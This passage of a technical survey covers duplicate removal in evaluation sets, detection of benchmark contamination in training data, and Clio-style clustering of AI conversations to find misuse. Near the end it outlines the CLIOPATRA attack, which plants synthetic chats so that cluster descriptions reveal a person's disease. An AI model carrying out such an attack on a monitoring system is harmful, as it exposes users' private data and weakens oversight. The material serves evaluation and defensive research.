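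Matching by wording is enough when repeats come from templates, light editing or copying between datasets. It needs no encoder, and a reviewer can see exactly which passages match. But it misses paraphrases and translations, so a set that combines requests from many authors or languages also needs a comparison by meaning.

Many systems use both methods, starting with the one that takes less computation. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes preparing web text for training by first removing documents with matching wording and then applying embeddings to the rest. CuratorKIT can search for exact copies, compare three-character runs with a default cutoff of 0.85, and compare embeddings, for which its documentation shows a cutoff of 0.92.

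Comparing wording can also mark a harmful prompt and a harmless variant as duplicates, because changing one word in a 200-word prompt leaves nearly all its character sequences intact. Unless two items are identical, a person should check that the difference doesn't matter before deleting either.

### Weighting groups instead of deleting items

A developer who is unsure whether items are duplicates can keep them all and give each less weight. Jin and colleagues weighted each question by one divided by the size of its group, so a group of 12 counted as one question. This raised the share of questions that Claude Opus 4.5 refused or left unanswered from 23.0% to 28.4%.

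These percentages are 46 refusals out of 200 questions and 46 out of 162, so the model must have answered every question that had a near-copy. The repeats had made it look less cautious than it was. Golchin and Wetter expect duplicates to make models look safer, which happens only if models refuse the repeated requests more often than the others. Jin and colleagues state that repeats don't shift the averages in expectation. That would be true if the repeated questions were a random sample, but here they all came from one source. Removing the repeats barely changed the ranking of the 12 models (rank correlation 0.99).

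Weighting also limits the damage from a wrong match. If a filter mistakes a harmless prompt for a duplicate of a harmful one it resembles, both stay in the evaluation at half weight, and a reviewer can still separate them. *CuraWeb* uses a similar compromise for training data. It replaces a fixed similarity cutoff of 0.95, which removed too much, with a weighted vote on documents that score between 0.90 and 1.00.

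Another option is to leave the average unchanged and correct only its margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the clustered standard error for this. A standard error (SE) measures how much an average would typically vary between samples of questions, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. For n items with scores s and average score m, the clustered version is:

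clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − m)(sⱼ − m) )

The sum counts each pair of different items in the same group twice, once in each order. If related items tend to score above or below average together, the sum is positive and the error grows, but if their scores are unrelated, the terms roughly cancel out. The formula therefore uses the model's results to measure how much the items repeat one another, although someone still has to define the groups.

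Apparent duplicates can add a lot of information, as Miller's results for MGSM show. This benchmark has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages. The clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, whereas perfect duplicates would have made it √10, or 3.16, times as large. By the design-effect formula, the correlation between versions of the same question was about 0.28. The 2,500 items therefore gave about as much information as 700 independent ones, almost three times the number of distinct questions. Keeping only one version of each question would have discarded most of that information. The correlation may be higher or lower for safety prompts, but a developer can calculate it from the results of any evaluation where it knows which prompts are related.

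Clustered standard errors usually need at least about 50 groups, according to *GYROval*. With only 11 to 20 groups, a significance test that should give a false positive 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also finds clustered standard errors unreliable for small test sets and favours a Bayesian method that models the groups directly. For larger sets, *evalci* (2026) provides a Python library that computes them.

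Deleting exact copies is still the simplest choice, since they cost money to run and add little information. For near-copies, a developer can compute the score with and without weighting the items. If the two scores differ by several points, as they did for Claude Opus 4.5, someone should read the repeated items before the developer publishes a single score.

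## Finding benchmark questions in training data

A model trained on a benchmark's questions can answer them without having the ability the benchmark measures. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding et al., 2024) defines contamination as any leakage of evaluation data into training data. Developers usually check for it by looking for runs of identical words, called n-grams, where n is the length of the run. OpenAI checked for 13 matching words in a row with GPT-3 and 50 matching characters with GPT-4, while Meta checked for eight matching tokens with Llama 3.

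The practice has changed little since then. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes a search that starts from eight matching tokens. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a lexical overlap check with a cutoff of 0.80 for any pair that includes an evaluation item. Both teams acknowledge that their methods can miss paraphrases and translations.

Rewording a question is enough to defeat such a search. One question in GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day". Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, had a language model change this to "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day" and reword the rest in the same way. The numbers and the answer stayed the same, but a search for ten matching words in a row found nothing. They then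 trained models with 13 billion parameters on reworded test questions and gave them the original tests:

| Benchmark | Before | After training on reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K, school maths | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval, programming | 36.0% | 81.1% |

GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval at the time. These gains are a worst case, because the models were trained on a reworded version of the whole test, 16 times over in the MMLU experiment. Real training data contains far fewer reworded test questions, mixed with far more unrelated text.

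### The LLM decontaminator

Yang and colleagues proposed a search in two stages, which they call the LLM decontaminator:

1. An encoder embeds the test questions and the training items, and a nearest-neighbour search finds the k training items closest to each question.
2. A strong language model, GPT-4 in their experiments, reads each question beside each of its k neighbours and decides whether the training item is a reworded version of the question.

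They compared this method with n-gram matching and with a plain similarity cutoff of 0.5. For each of three MMLU subjects, they tested 100 pairs made up of a question and its reworded version, and 100 random pairs. The table gives F1 scores for two of the subjects. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so it is 1 for a perfect method and 0 for one that finds nothing.

| Method | Algebra, reworded | Algebra, in Chinese | US history, reworded | US history, in Chinese |
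|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten matching words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English encoder, cutoff 0.5 | 0.985 | 0.179 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Multilingual encoder, cutoff 0.5 | 0.934 | 0.939 | 0.111 | 0.985 |
| LLM decontaminator | 0.960 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.980 |

The cutoff worked well in some columns and failed in others. The multilingual encoder's F1 of 0.111 means it recognised only about 6 of the 100 reworded history questions, although it recognised nearly all of their Chinese translations. Yang and colleagues also found that different questions are much closer together in some subjects than in others. A cutoff of 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions, while one of 0.8 would miss reworded sociology questions.

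The judge's high scores come from an easy test, since half of the pairs were random. In real use, the judge receives only the nearest neighbours of each question, which are much harder to tell from reworded copies.

Yang and colleagues then searched real training sets for reworded HumanEval problems. They found versions of 18.9% of the problems in a sample of The Stack, a large collection of source code, and 12.8% in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated. One HumanEval problem is to write a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n, and CodeAlpaca contains the same task with different code. This overlap can arise without anyone copying the benchmark, because a model asked for programming exercises will produce common ones.

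A GSM8K test question about the ages of Emil, his father and his brother has the same structure as a training set question about Diane, Alex and Allison, but different numbers. The training question shows how to find the answer without revealing it. Researchers left undecided whether this kind of overlap counts as contamination.

### A definition based on what the model learns

Spiesberger and colleagues resolve such cases with the functional definition from the first section, which counts a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, even if the two differ in wording, programming language or subject. They call training on semantic duplicates "soft contamination".

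One example comes from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks. The test problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The training problem is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the test problem becomes a special case of the training problem, and the same short algorithm solves both.

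This definition covers much more than rewording. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort 2,350 confirmed pairs from MBPP and CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, by type. The largest group, different problems with the same algorithm, made up 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs. Near-verbatim copies, paraphrases and translations together were only 27% and 30%. Someone who considers a different problem with the same solution legitimate practice material would therefore not count much of what they report as contamination. Their judge also accepted training items that supply the key insight for a test problem, which is a looser standard than the definition.

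### Searching the training data of Olmo 3

Few developers publish their training data, so Spiesberger and colleagues searched the data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They embedded all of its post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 350 million texts in total. For each benchmark problem, they took up to 100 of the closest matches from each of five training datasets. They used Gemini 3 Flash to judge every pair and the larger Gemini 3 Pro to recheck the pairs that Flash flagged.

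Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. Spiesberger and colleagues then applied published decontamination methods to the confirmed pairs. The table shows the share each method would have removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's match of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
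| GPT-3's match of 13 words | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's own filter | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's filter | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| Code encoder, cutoff 0.8 | not run | 0.20% |
| All methods combined, including two not listed | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These rates partly reflect where the pairs came from. The Olmo team had already filtered its data for benchmark questions, so some of the duplicates that such methods catch were probably gone before the search began. Even so, the reinforcement-learning data still contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the team had reported a score. The team has since corrected this.

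#### The judge's errors

Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand to check the judge. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task. It did worse when the test item was only a special case or a component of the training item, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. In each category of non-duplicates, it wrongly labelled at most 5.5% of pairs as duplicates.

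They conclude that their figures are lower bounds, because the judge missed more duplicates than it wrongly reported. This is convincing for MBPP, where a large share of the candidates were duplicates, but less so for CodeForces. Checking 100 candidates from each of five datasets for 468 problems gives up to 234,000 pairs, of which only 1,150, or about 0.5%, were confirmed as duplicates. Wrongly accepting 0.5% of the other pairs would produce about that many false duplicates. The hand-labelled sample had only 23 CodeForces problems in each category, too few to rule out such an error rate, although the second model should have removed some of the errors.

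### How the duplicate rate rises with similarity

Spiesberger and colleagues also used the judge's verdicts to measure how often pairs at a given cosine similarity were real duplicates. They sampled the pairs from the 0.1% of training items closest to each problem. Below a cosine of about 0.35, fewer than 1% of the pairs were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60% to 85% above 0.8.

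When the share of duplicates rises steadily with the similarity score, the score is useful for ranking candidates, but no cutoff works well. Suppose 1,000 candidates score around 0.6 and 40% of them are duplicates, while 100 candidates score above 0.8 and 70% of them are duplicates. A cutoff of 0.8 finds only 70 of the 470 duplicates and wrongly flags 30 items, while a cutoff of 0.5 finds all 470 but wrongly flags 630.

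The curve also depends on the encoder and the subject. In *Physics-R1*, Yang (2026) compared 42,000 physics and chemistry training examples with six sets of physics problems, using the mxbai encoder and a cutoff of 0.85. N-gram matching had found no overlap. The embedding search returned 4,846 pairs, of which a language-model judge confirmed 134 (2.8%) as duplicates. All pairs at 0.95 or above were duplicates, compared with 1.5% of those just above the cutoff. A cosine of 0.85 was therefore almost no evidence of duplication in this search, although it was strong evidence in the Olmo search.

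In a second physics dataset, lowering the similarity cutoff from 0.90 to 0.80 raised the share of items flagged as leaked from 4.7% to 27.1%. A published contamination rate therefore means little unless the cutoff and encoder are also reported. The physics judge is a model, and its verdicts were checked only through some manual spot checks, not against a human-labelled sample.

#### The natural rate

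The estimate of 4 duplicates in 10,000 training items, which the first section used, comes from the same sample. For MBPP, 40% of the closest 0.1% of training items were duplicates:

0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004, or 4 in 10,000

The rate of 4 duplicates per 10,000 training items applies to each MBPP task separately. The estimate counts no duplicates outside the closest 0.1%, so it is conservative. However, it conflicts with a statement elsewhere in the study that each MBPP task has tens to a hundred duplicates in the whole collection. At 4 in 10,000, a collection of 350 million texts would contain 140,000 duplicates of each task. The lower figure probably covers only the pairs that the judge examined, at most 500 per task.

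The rate also applies to very simple tasks that appear all over the web, such as computing the volume of a sphere or picking the even numbers from a list. Harder benchmarks should have far fewer duplicates, and the CodeForces results suggest that they do.

### Whether duplicates raise scores

To test whether duplicates affect a model's score, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of one half, and tested it on both. They generated the semantic duplicates themselves. For MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, they wrote new stories around the same clues. For comparison, they trained the model on the items in its own training data that were closest to the benchmark by cosine similarity but weren't duplicates. The table shows accuracy on the half that the model had not trained on.

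| Training material | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
| Exact copies of the other half | 87.3% | 43.4% | 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates of the other half | 86.0–87.9% | 28.4–36.8% | 53.6% |
| Closest items that were not duplicates | 65.3–68.6% | 22.9% | 48.8% |

Training on duplicates of some MuSR mysteries raised accuracy on the others by about 20 points, while training on the closest other items raised it by at most 2.6 points. This is the study's main evidence that similarity of topic doesn't explain the gains, but it is weaker than it looks. The highest cosine similarity between MuSR and the training data was only about 0.4, so even the closest items were not close, and the test shows little about items that are almost duplicates.

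The comparison is fairer on MBPP, where the neighbours were much closer. Semantic duplicates beat the other neighbours by 4.8 points, but each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance could explain the difference. On ZebraLogic, the closest items were mostly much easier puzzles, and training on them reduced accuracy by 14 points. The semantic duplicates didn't help there either, so an item can meet the definition of a semantic duplicate without being useful for training.

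Part of the MuSR gain comes from the solutions rather than the questions. Models trained for three passes on items with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 86% to 87%. They reached about 81% to 83% when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the solutions.

#### Control benchmarks

Spiesberger and colleagues describe the gains as shallow, meaning they extend to other questions in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. To check this, they paired each benchmark with a control from a similar field. Scores on the MuSR control, a set of detective stories called TrueDetective, stayed flat. But Olmo 3 scored 28% on it before training, and guessing would give about 24%, so the stories may have been too hard to show any improvement. The ZebraLogic control consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles.

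The most suitable control was HumanEval, which, like MBPP, tests programming. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and say the controls whose scores stayed flat are weak evidence.

#### Training at the natural rate

In a further experiment with fewer duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. They trained three models on this mixture and, separately, on a clean version. After ten passes through the data, the models trained on the mixture scored higher on the other 125 mysteries than those trained on the clean version, by 11.4 points (Olmo 3), 9.9 points (Qwen3) and 11.4 points (Qwen3.5).

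For Olmo 3, about half of this gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. The two versions had scored about the same after five passes. The results for the Qwen models are stronger because both were already ahead of their clean versions after five passes.

The experiment used four duplicates per 10,000 examples, the rate measured for MBPP. This rate is realistic for simple programming tasks but not for murder mysteries, because the search found no MuSR duplicates in the Olmo data. The experiment shows that a small proportion of duplicates can raise scores, but not how much they have raised any published MuSR result.

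### Fields in which all texts look alike

Specialised texts share so much vocabulary that an encoder may place all of them close together. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a check of a Cisco cybersecurity model's training data for benchmark questions. One test question asked what security problem could arise from comparing two strings with the "==" operator. The search matched it to a general question about "==" and "===" in JavaScript, with a cosine similarity above 0.75. The researchers raised their cutoff to 0.8 to reduce such matches and had a language model check some of the remaining ones.

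The table compares the share of benchmark questions flagged by similarity with the share that the judge confirmed. Tülu 3 is a general post-training dataset, and Primus-Reasoning is a security dataset whose developers disclosed that they built it from CTIBench tasks.

| Benchmark and training data | Flagged by similarity | Confirmed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric-500 (security) in Tülu 3 | 28.0% | 0.6% |
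| GSM8K (maths) in Tülu 3 | 83.0% | 4.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) in Tülu 3 | 100% | 46.3% |
| CTIBench-RCM (security) in Primus-Reasoning | 91.5% | 74.9% |

The higher cutoff was clearly not enough for security questions, and it did no better for school maths, where texts also follow a few standard patterns. The confirmed shares may be somewhat low, since the judge checked only a subset of the matches. In the last row, a search for exact copies found 83.1% of the questions, more than the judge confirmed, partly because the similarity search ignored pairs above 0.95 on the assumption that exact matching would catch them. This kind of similarity search therefore has to run alongside text matching.

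Even with a very high similarity cutoff, embeddings can match medical images of different patients. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, compared test images with 1.85 million figures from medical papers. They set the cutoff at a cosine similarity of about 0.98, a level that only 1% of the figures reached with their own nearest neighbour. With one encoder, 19.8% of the images in the SLAKE benchmark had a match above the cutoff, and with another, 4.2% did. When they examined 20 flagged images by hand, the matches showed the same kind of scan from the same angle but of different patients, with at most one doubtful case. None of 2,000 paintings had a match above the cutoff, so a test on unrelated images would not have revealed these false matches.

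Labelled examples from the field are a better basis for a cutoff. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, had two annotators label 180 claims as contaminated or not, then tested cutoffs from 0 to 1 against these labels and chose 0.6. Like calibration, this method can't help where duplicates and other close items have the same scores, as in the security and medical searches.

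### Matching word by word

A search can also allow for changes in wording without reducing each text to a single vector. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that compares phrases word by word, using one fixed vector for each word. It can search 1.4 trillion tokens of web text in about 0.3 seconds.

The tool starts with the first word of the query and lists similar words. It then extends each one word at a time, and drops every phrase that doesn't occur in the collection or is no longer similar enough to the query. Dropping them early keeps the number of candidates manageable. The similarity of two phrases depends mostly on their worst-matching words. "Gold" and "bronze" have a cosine similarity of 0.63 and "medal" and "medals" have 0.85, so "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score 0.62. Extra or missing words lower the score, but common ones such as "the"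 lower it only slightly.

Yoneda and colleagues split each test question into all its runs of ten tokens. They flagged a question if at least 80% of these runs had a match with a similarity of 0.6 or more. They tested 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. Exact matching flagged 338, and the soft search added 36, few enough to check by hand. Of these 36, 29 were real cases. Eighteen had small changes such as an added comma, and 11 had the same text with different numbers. For example, one question in the MATH benchmark asks for the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11. The web text contained the same problem with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19, followed by its solution.

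The soft search was right in 81% of its additional cases, far more often than the similarity cutoffs in the physics and security searches. But it found only 29 cases beyond those from exact matching, because it matches only texts that follow the question almost word for word. It can't match "U.S." with "United States", and it would miss most of the semantic duplicates in the Olmo data. The method suits a developer who wants to find lightly edited copies with few false alarms and can store an index of 21.6 terabytes.

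### How many candidates to check

In a two-stage search, the number of neighbours passed to the judge matters more than any cutoff. Yang and colleagues checked only the single closest item in some of their searches, including their search of CodeAlpaca. In the Olmo data, this would have worked for MBPP, where the closest item was a duplicate for about 90% of problems. For CodeForces, the closest item was a duplicate for only 28.4% of problems, while 75.9% had a duplicate among the closest 100 items in each dataset. Checking only the closest item would have missed more than six in ten of the affected problems.

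Embedding similarity is useful for finding possible duplicates, but it does not reliably show which candidates are duplicates. It narrowed 350 million texts to a few hundred per problem, and these usually included a duplicate, though often not at the top of the ranking. It is unknown how many more duplicates rank below the first 100, but Spiesberger and colleagues expect a deeper search to find duplicates for more CodeForces problems.

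They recommend replacing similarity cutoffs with a small, openly available model that judges pairs, and they trained two prototypes on their judge's verdicts. In a test set where a quarter of the pairs were duplicates, the CodeForces prototype found 83.6% of the duplicates and wrongly flagged 3 of the 384 other pairs (0.8%). Only about 0.5% of the real CodeForces candidates were duplicates, so at the same error rates, false alarms would outnumber the duplicates it found by almost two to one. A stronger judge or a person would still have to check the flagged pairs, but would have about 99% fewer pairs to read.

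## Grouping conversations and harms into clusters

Clustering doesn't need a known text to compare against, as a moderation filter or a contamination search does, so AI companies use it to look for kinds of use and misuse that nobody has listed in advance. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the best-documented system of this kind, which Anthropic built to study conversations with its Claude models without having staff read them. Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights, and in 2026 the company let three outside research groups use it.

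### From conversations to named groups

Clio works in six steps:

1. A small language model reads each conversation and answers a fixed question about it, such as what the user is asking for. The answer is at most two sentences long and should leave out names and other identifying details.
2. An encoder embeds the answer. Clio uses all-mpnet, one of the encoders that Tacheny compared.
3. K-means sorts the embeddings into groups.
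4. A larger language model names and describes each group. It receives 50 random answers from the group and the 50 closest answers outside it, so that the name can reflect the difference.
5. The software drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a language model removes descriptions that still contain private information.
6. A language model arranges the groups into broader categories.

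One user in a public collection of chats asked how to reduce GPU load while training a language model. Clio placed the request in a group about developing language models. Two levels up in the hierarchy, the request shared the group "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields" with a philosophical question about what is real.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, of which $45 is for reading each conversation and answering the question about it.

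### Choosing what similarity will be about

An embedding of a whole conversation would reflect its subject, language, length and tone. Clio has a model answer a question about each conversation and embeds only the answer, so the question determines what the groups have in common. If the question is about the topic, two requests for tax advice are close together. If it is about the user's prompting style, a curt request for tax advice may be closer to a curt request for a recipe than to a polite request for tax advice. The model always answers in English, so the encoder never has to compare texts in different languages.

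The embedding can't reflect anything the summary leaves out. Reviewers checked 200 conversations and found 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors occurred in long conversations about several topics, where the summary omitted some of the requests.

A badly worded question can also produce a pattern that isn't in the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, the model will name one, however minor, and recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". Anthropic withheld all the answers to one question from researchers at Oxford because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading groups.

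Such errors are hard to find because the researchers can't read the conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the outside groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Some questions that worked well there still gave misleading categories on Claude conversations, which are less casual.

### What k-means minimises

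K-means looks for groups whose members lie close to their group's centre. For k groups, it tries to make this total as small as possible:

J = sum over groups j = 1, …, k of [ sum over members x of group j of ‖x − cⱼ‖² ]

Here cⱼ is the average of the embeddings in group j, and ‖x − cⱼ‖² is the squared distance from an embedding x to that average. Neither of the algorithm's two steps, reassigning embeddings and moving centres, can raise J, so the algorithm always converges, though not always to the best grouping. The squared distance between two embeddings of length 1 is 2 − 2 × their cosine, so a higher cosine means a shorter distance.

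Suppose each conversation has only two numbers, one for its topic and one for its purpose:

| Request | Topic | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a phishing email | 0 | 0 |
| Write a phishing email | 0 | 2 |
| Store household chemicals safely | 4 | 0 |
| Make a poisonous gas from household chemicals | 4 | 2 |

Grouping by topic puts the centres at (0, 1) and (4, 1). Every request is at a squared distance of 1 from its centre, so J is 4. Grouping by purpose puts the centres at (2, 0) and (2, 2), and J is 16. The best grouping under k-means is the one with the lowest J, which here puts each harmful request with a harmless one because the topics are further apart than the purposes.

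The result also depends on the starting centres. If they are at (2, 0) and (2, 2) in this example, every request is already assigned to its nearest centre, so the algorithm stops with J at 16. Analysts usually run k-means from several random starts and keep the clustering with the lowest J.

A question about the user's purpose could bring the two harmful requests closer together. But conversations don't always reveal a purpose, and Tamkin and colleagues list this among Clio's fundamental limitations.

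### How well Clio recovers known topics

Tamkin and colleagues checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 groups by hand. The names were accurate for 99% of the groups made from ordinary conversations and 96% of the groups made from conversations that safety tools had flagged. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there.

Tamkin and colleagues also tested the whole Clio system on synthetic conversations in 15 languages. One set had 19,476 conversations on 20 ordinary topics, and the other had 19,488 on 18 harmful or unethical topics, such as making illegal drugs. Clio grouped the conversations without knowing the topics, and Claude then matched each group to one topic from the original list. In the ordinary set, 94% of conversations were placed under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. In the harmful set, 84% were, which left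 about 3,100 conversations under the wrong topic. The researchers attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about harmful material and partly to overlap between the topics.

These figures probably overstate Clio's accuracy in real use, where no correct list exists. When Clio created its own broad categories for the ordinary set, most were sensible, but it placed many questions about geopolitics in a category about explaining complex topics and fixing technology problems. The test topics also averaged about 1,000 conversations each, so the results don't show how Clio handles rare harms. Anthropic says the accuracy figures apply only to questions about topics, not to those about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions.

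### Finding coordinated misuse

Clio has been most useful for finding misuse that looks harmless in individual conversations. It revealed a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found that they were working together and removed them. Another group contained sexual role-play from many accounts that all used the same complex prompt. These cases suit k-means because many similar conversations form a dense group of their own.

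Tamkin and colleagues also used the groups to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. For each group, they compared Claude's average concern score with the share of conversations the classifiers flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, and the groups where they disagreed pointed to errors. The classifiers often flagged résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

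Staff treat such groups as leads to investigate, and Anthropic does not ban accounts based on a group alone. Grouping errors therefore do much less harm than they would in an automatic filter.

### When a group's size is mistaken for the frequency of a harm

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 conversations, nearly all about tracking phones:

| What the user wants | Conversations | Group, if there are two |
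|---|---|---|
| Find their own lost phone | 600 | A |
| Check whether a partner is tracking them | 290 | B |
| Track a partner secretly | 80 | B |
| Track a journalist to find a source | 10 | B |
| Get a soup recipe | 20 | A |

The soup recipes end up in group A because k-means assigns every item to a group. Group B mixes people who fear a stalker with people who want to stalk someone. If the naming model calls group B "Track a partner's phone secretly", a reader may conclude that 38% of the conversations are harmful, when the true share is 9%. If the name is "Get advice on phone tracking", the report won't show the harm.

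With five groups, k-means might separate all five purposes. But if the software drops groups with fewer than 25 conversations, it removes the requests about journalists as well as the soup recipes. The analyst has to choose the number of groups without knowing how many purposes there are. *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) reports that choosing up to 20% too many or too few groups has little effect on accuracy, but an analyst looking for unknown harms could be wrong by much more than that.

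A rare harm inside a large group can also go unnoticed when the model names the group. If 10 of 1,000 conversations in a group are harmful, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. Harms that take many forms are especially likely to be missed. In the Kim study of prompts, requests for disinformation were the least likely to have neighbours from the same category, so k-means would probably scatter them over several groups.

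Clio's cluster names are also biased towards harm, because the model that writes them is told that names which clearly describe harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". This helps staff find misuse, but Anthropic warns that ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice", and that a name can make a cluster sound worse than its typical conversation.

A group's size can be misleading even when its name is accurate. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics, but each conversation counts towards only one group. In some studies, Tamkin and colleagues sampled Claude's individual replies and then looked up the conversations they came from, so longer conversations were more likely to be included. A single network of automated accounts can also make a rare activity look common.

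Anthropic advises against using the groups to estimate how common a harm is, and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead. Another option is to label a random sample of conversations from each group, multiply the harmful share by the group's size, and add up the results. In the phone example, about 24% of group B and none of group A would be harmful, which gives the correct total of about 90 conversations. This works even when groups mix purposes, because the estimate depends on the conversations' labels rather than the groups' names.

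### Privacy and the loss of small groups

The minimum size exists because a description of a few conversations could identify someone. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested this protection by planting strings such as invented email addresses in 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the group descriptions quoted conversations, they revealed a planted string in 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. After Mehta set a minimum group size of 25 conversations and removed text that looked like contact details or planted strings, the descriptions revealed none. The filter targeted the patterns Mehta had planted, so the test doesn't show how well it would handle private details in other forms.

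These protections reduced the number of published groups from 54 to 32. The lost groups contained about 7% of the planted strings, and so probably about 7% of the conversations. A minimum size can therefore remove a large share of the kinds of use while removing few of the conversations. Mehta grouped the conversations by their words instead of learned embeddings, but the same thing can happen with any clustering method that produces many small groups.

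A minimum cluster size can hide a rare harm completely. The outside studies at Anthropic each used about 250,000 conversations. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about 25 times in such a sample, so a minimum of 50 would hide it. Anthropic also merges some groups that are too small, which can combine unrelated activities. For its own safety investigations, it drops the minimum and can trace results back to accounts. Even then, Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

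Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that a minimum group size does not stop an attacker who can add conversations to the sample. They built a local copy of Clio and added synthetic medical chats to 1,000 real ones. The simulated attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and planted conversations designed to be grouped with that person's chat. With Qwen models running the system, the attacker confidently named a disease in 65% of cases, and those answers were almost always right. With Claude models, the attacker did so in 17% of cases, and those answers were always right. In a related test, the language model meant to catch private information approved all 163 revealing descriptions.

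The attack became less effective in larger samples. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, it succeeded for 2% of the targets, even though the attacker knew five symptoms.

Anthropic considers such an attack impractical because an attacker wouldn't know the study's questions or when sampling would happen. It also commissioned privacy researchers at Imperial College London to audit the groups before their release, and in two weeks they failed to identify anyone. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. The audit covered only the finished groups from the three outside studies, so it doesn't show whether a planted attack would work. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially in future studies, which will protect people better but hide more of the rare harms.

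### How much the groups change from run to run

Anthropic states that two runs on the same data will produce different groups. Researchers usually measure such changes with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which compares two groupings of the same items. It starts from the share of pairs that both groupings treat alike, either by putting the two items together or by keeping them apart, and then corrects for chance:

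ARI = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

An ARI of 1 means identical groupings, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. *TriTopic* (2026) reports that standard topic-clustering software often reaches an ARI of just 0.72 or so between runs that differ only in the random seed. With ten groups of equal size, this means that two runs agree on whether two items belong together for about 95% of pairs, compared with about 82% by chance. About a quarter of the pairs that share a group in one run are still separated in the next. A group that appears to shrink by a quarter from one month to the next may therefore not reflect any change in use.

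Changing the encoder can have a much larger effect. *ISBC* (2026), which converts embeddings into interpretable yes-or-no codes, compared groupings of the same documents from different encoders and found an ARI of only 0.045 to 0.169. These groups were very narrow because every document in a group had to have the same code, so broad k-means groups would probably agree more. Even so, an analyst who changes encoders shouldn't compare group sizes from before and after.

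Stable results aren't necessarily correct. *JE-IRT* (2025) ran k-means on embeddings of exam questions with ten random seeds, and the quality scores barely changed. But the groups matched the questions' actual subjects only moderately and were poorly separated. Nearly equal scores also don't prove that the same questions were grouped together each time. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) similarly found that repeated runs of an older method based on word counts generally agreed with one another more than with the true topics.

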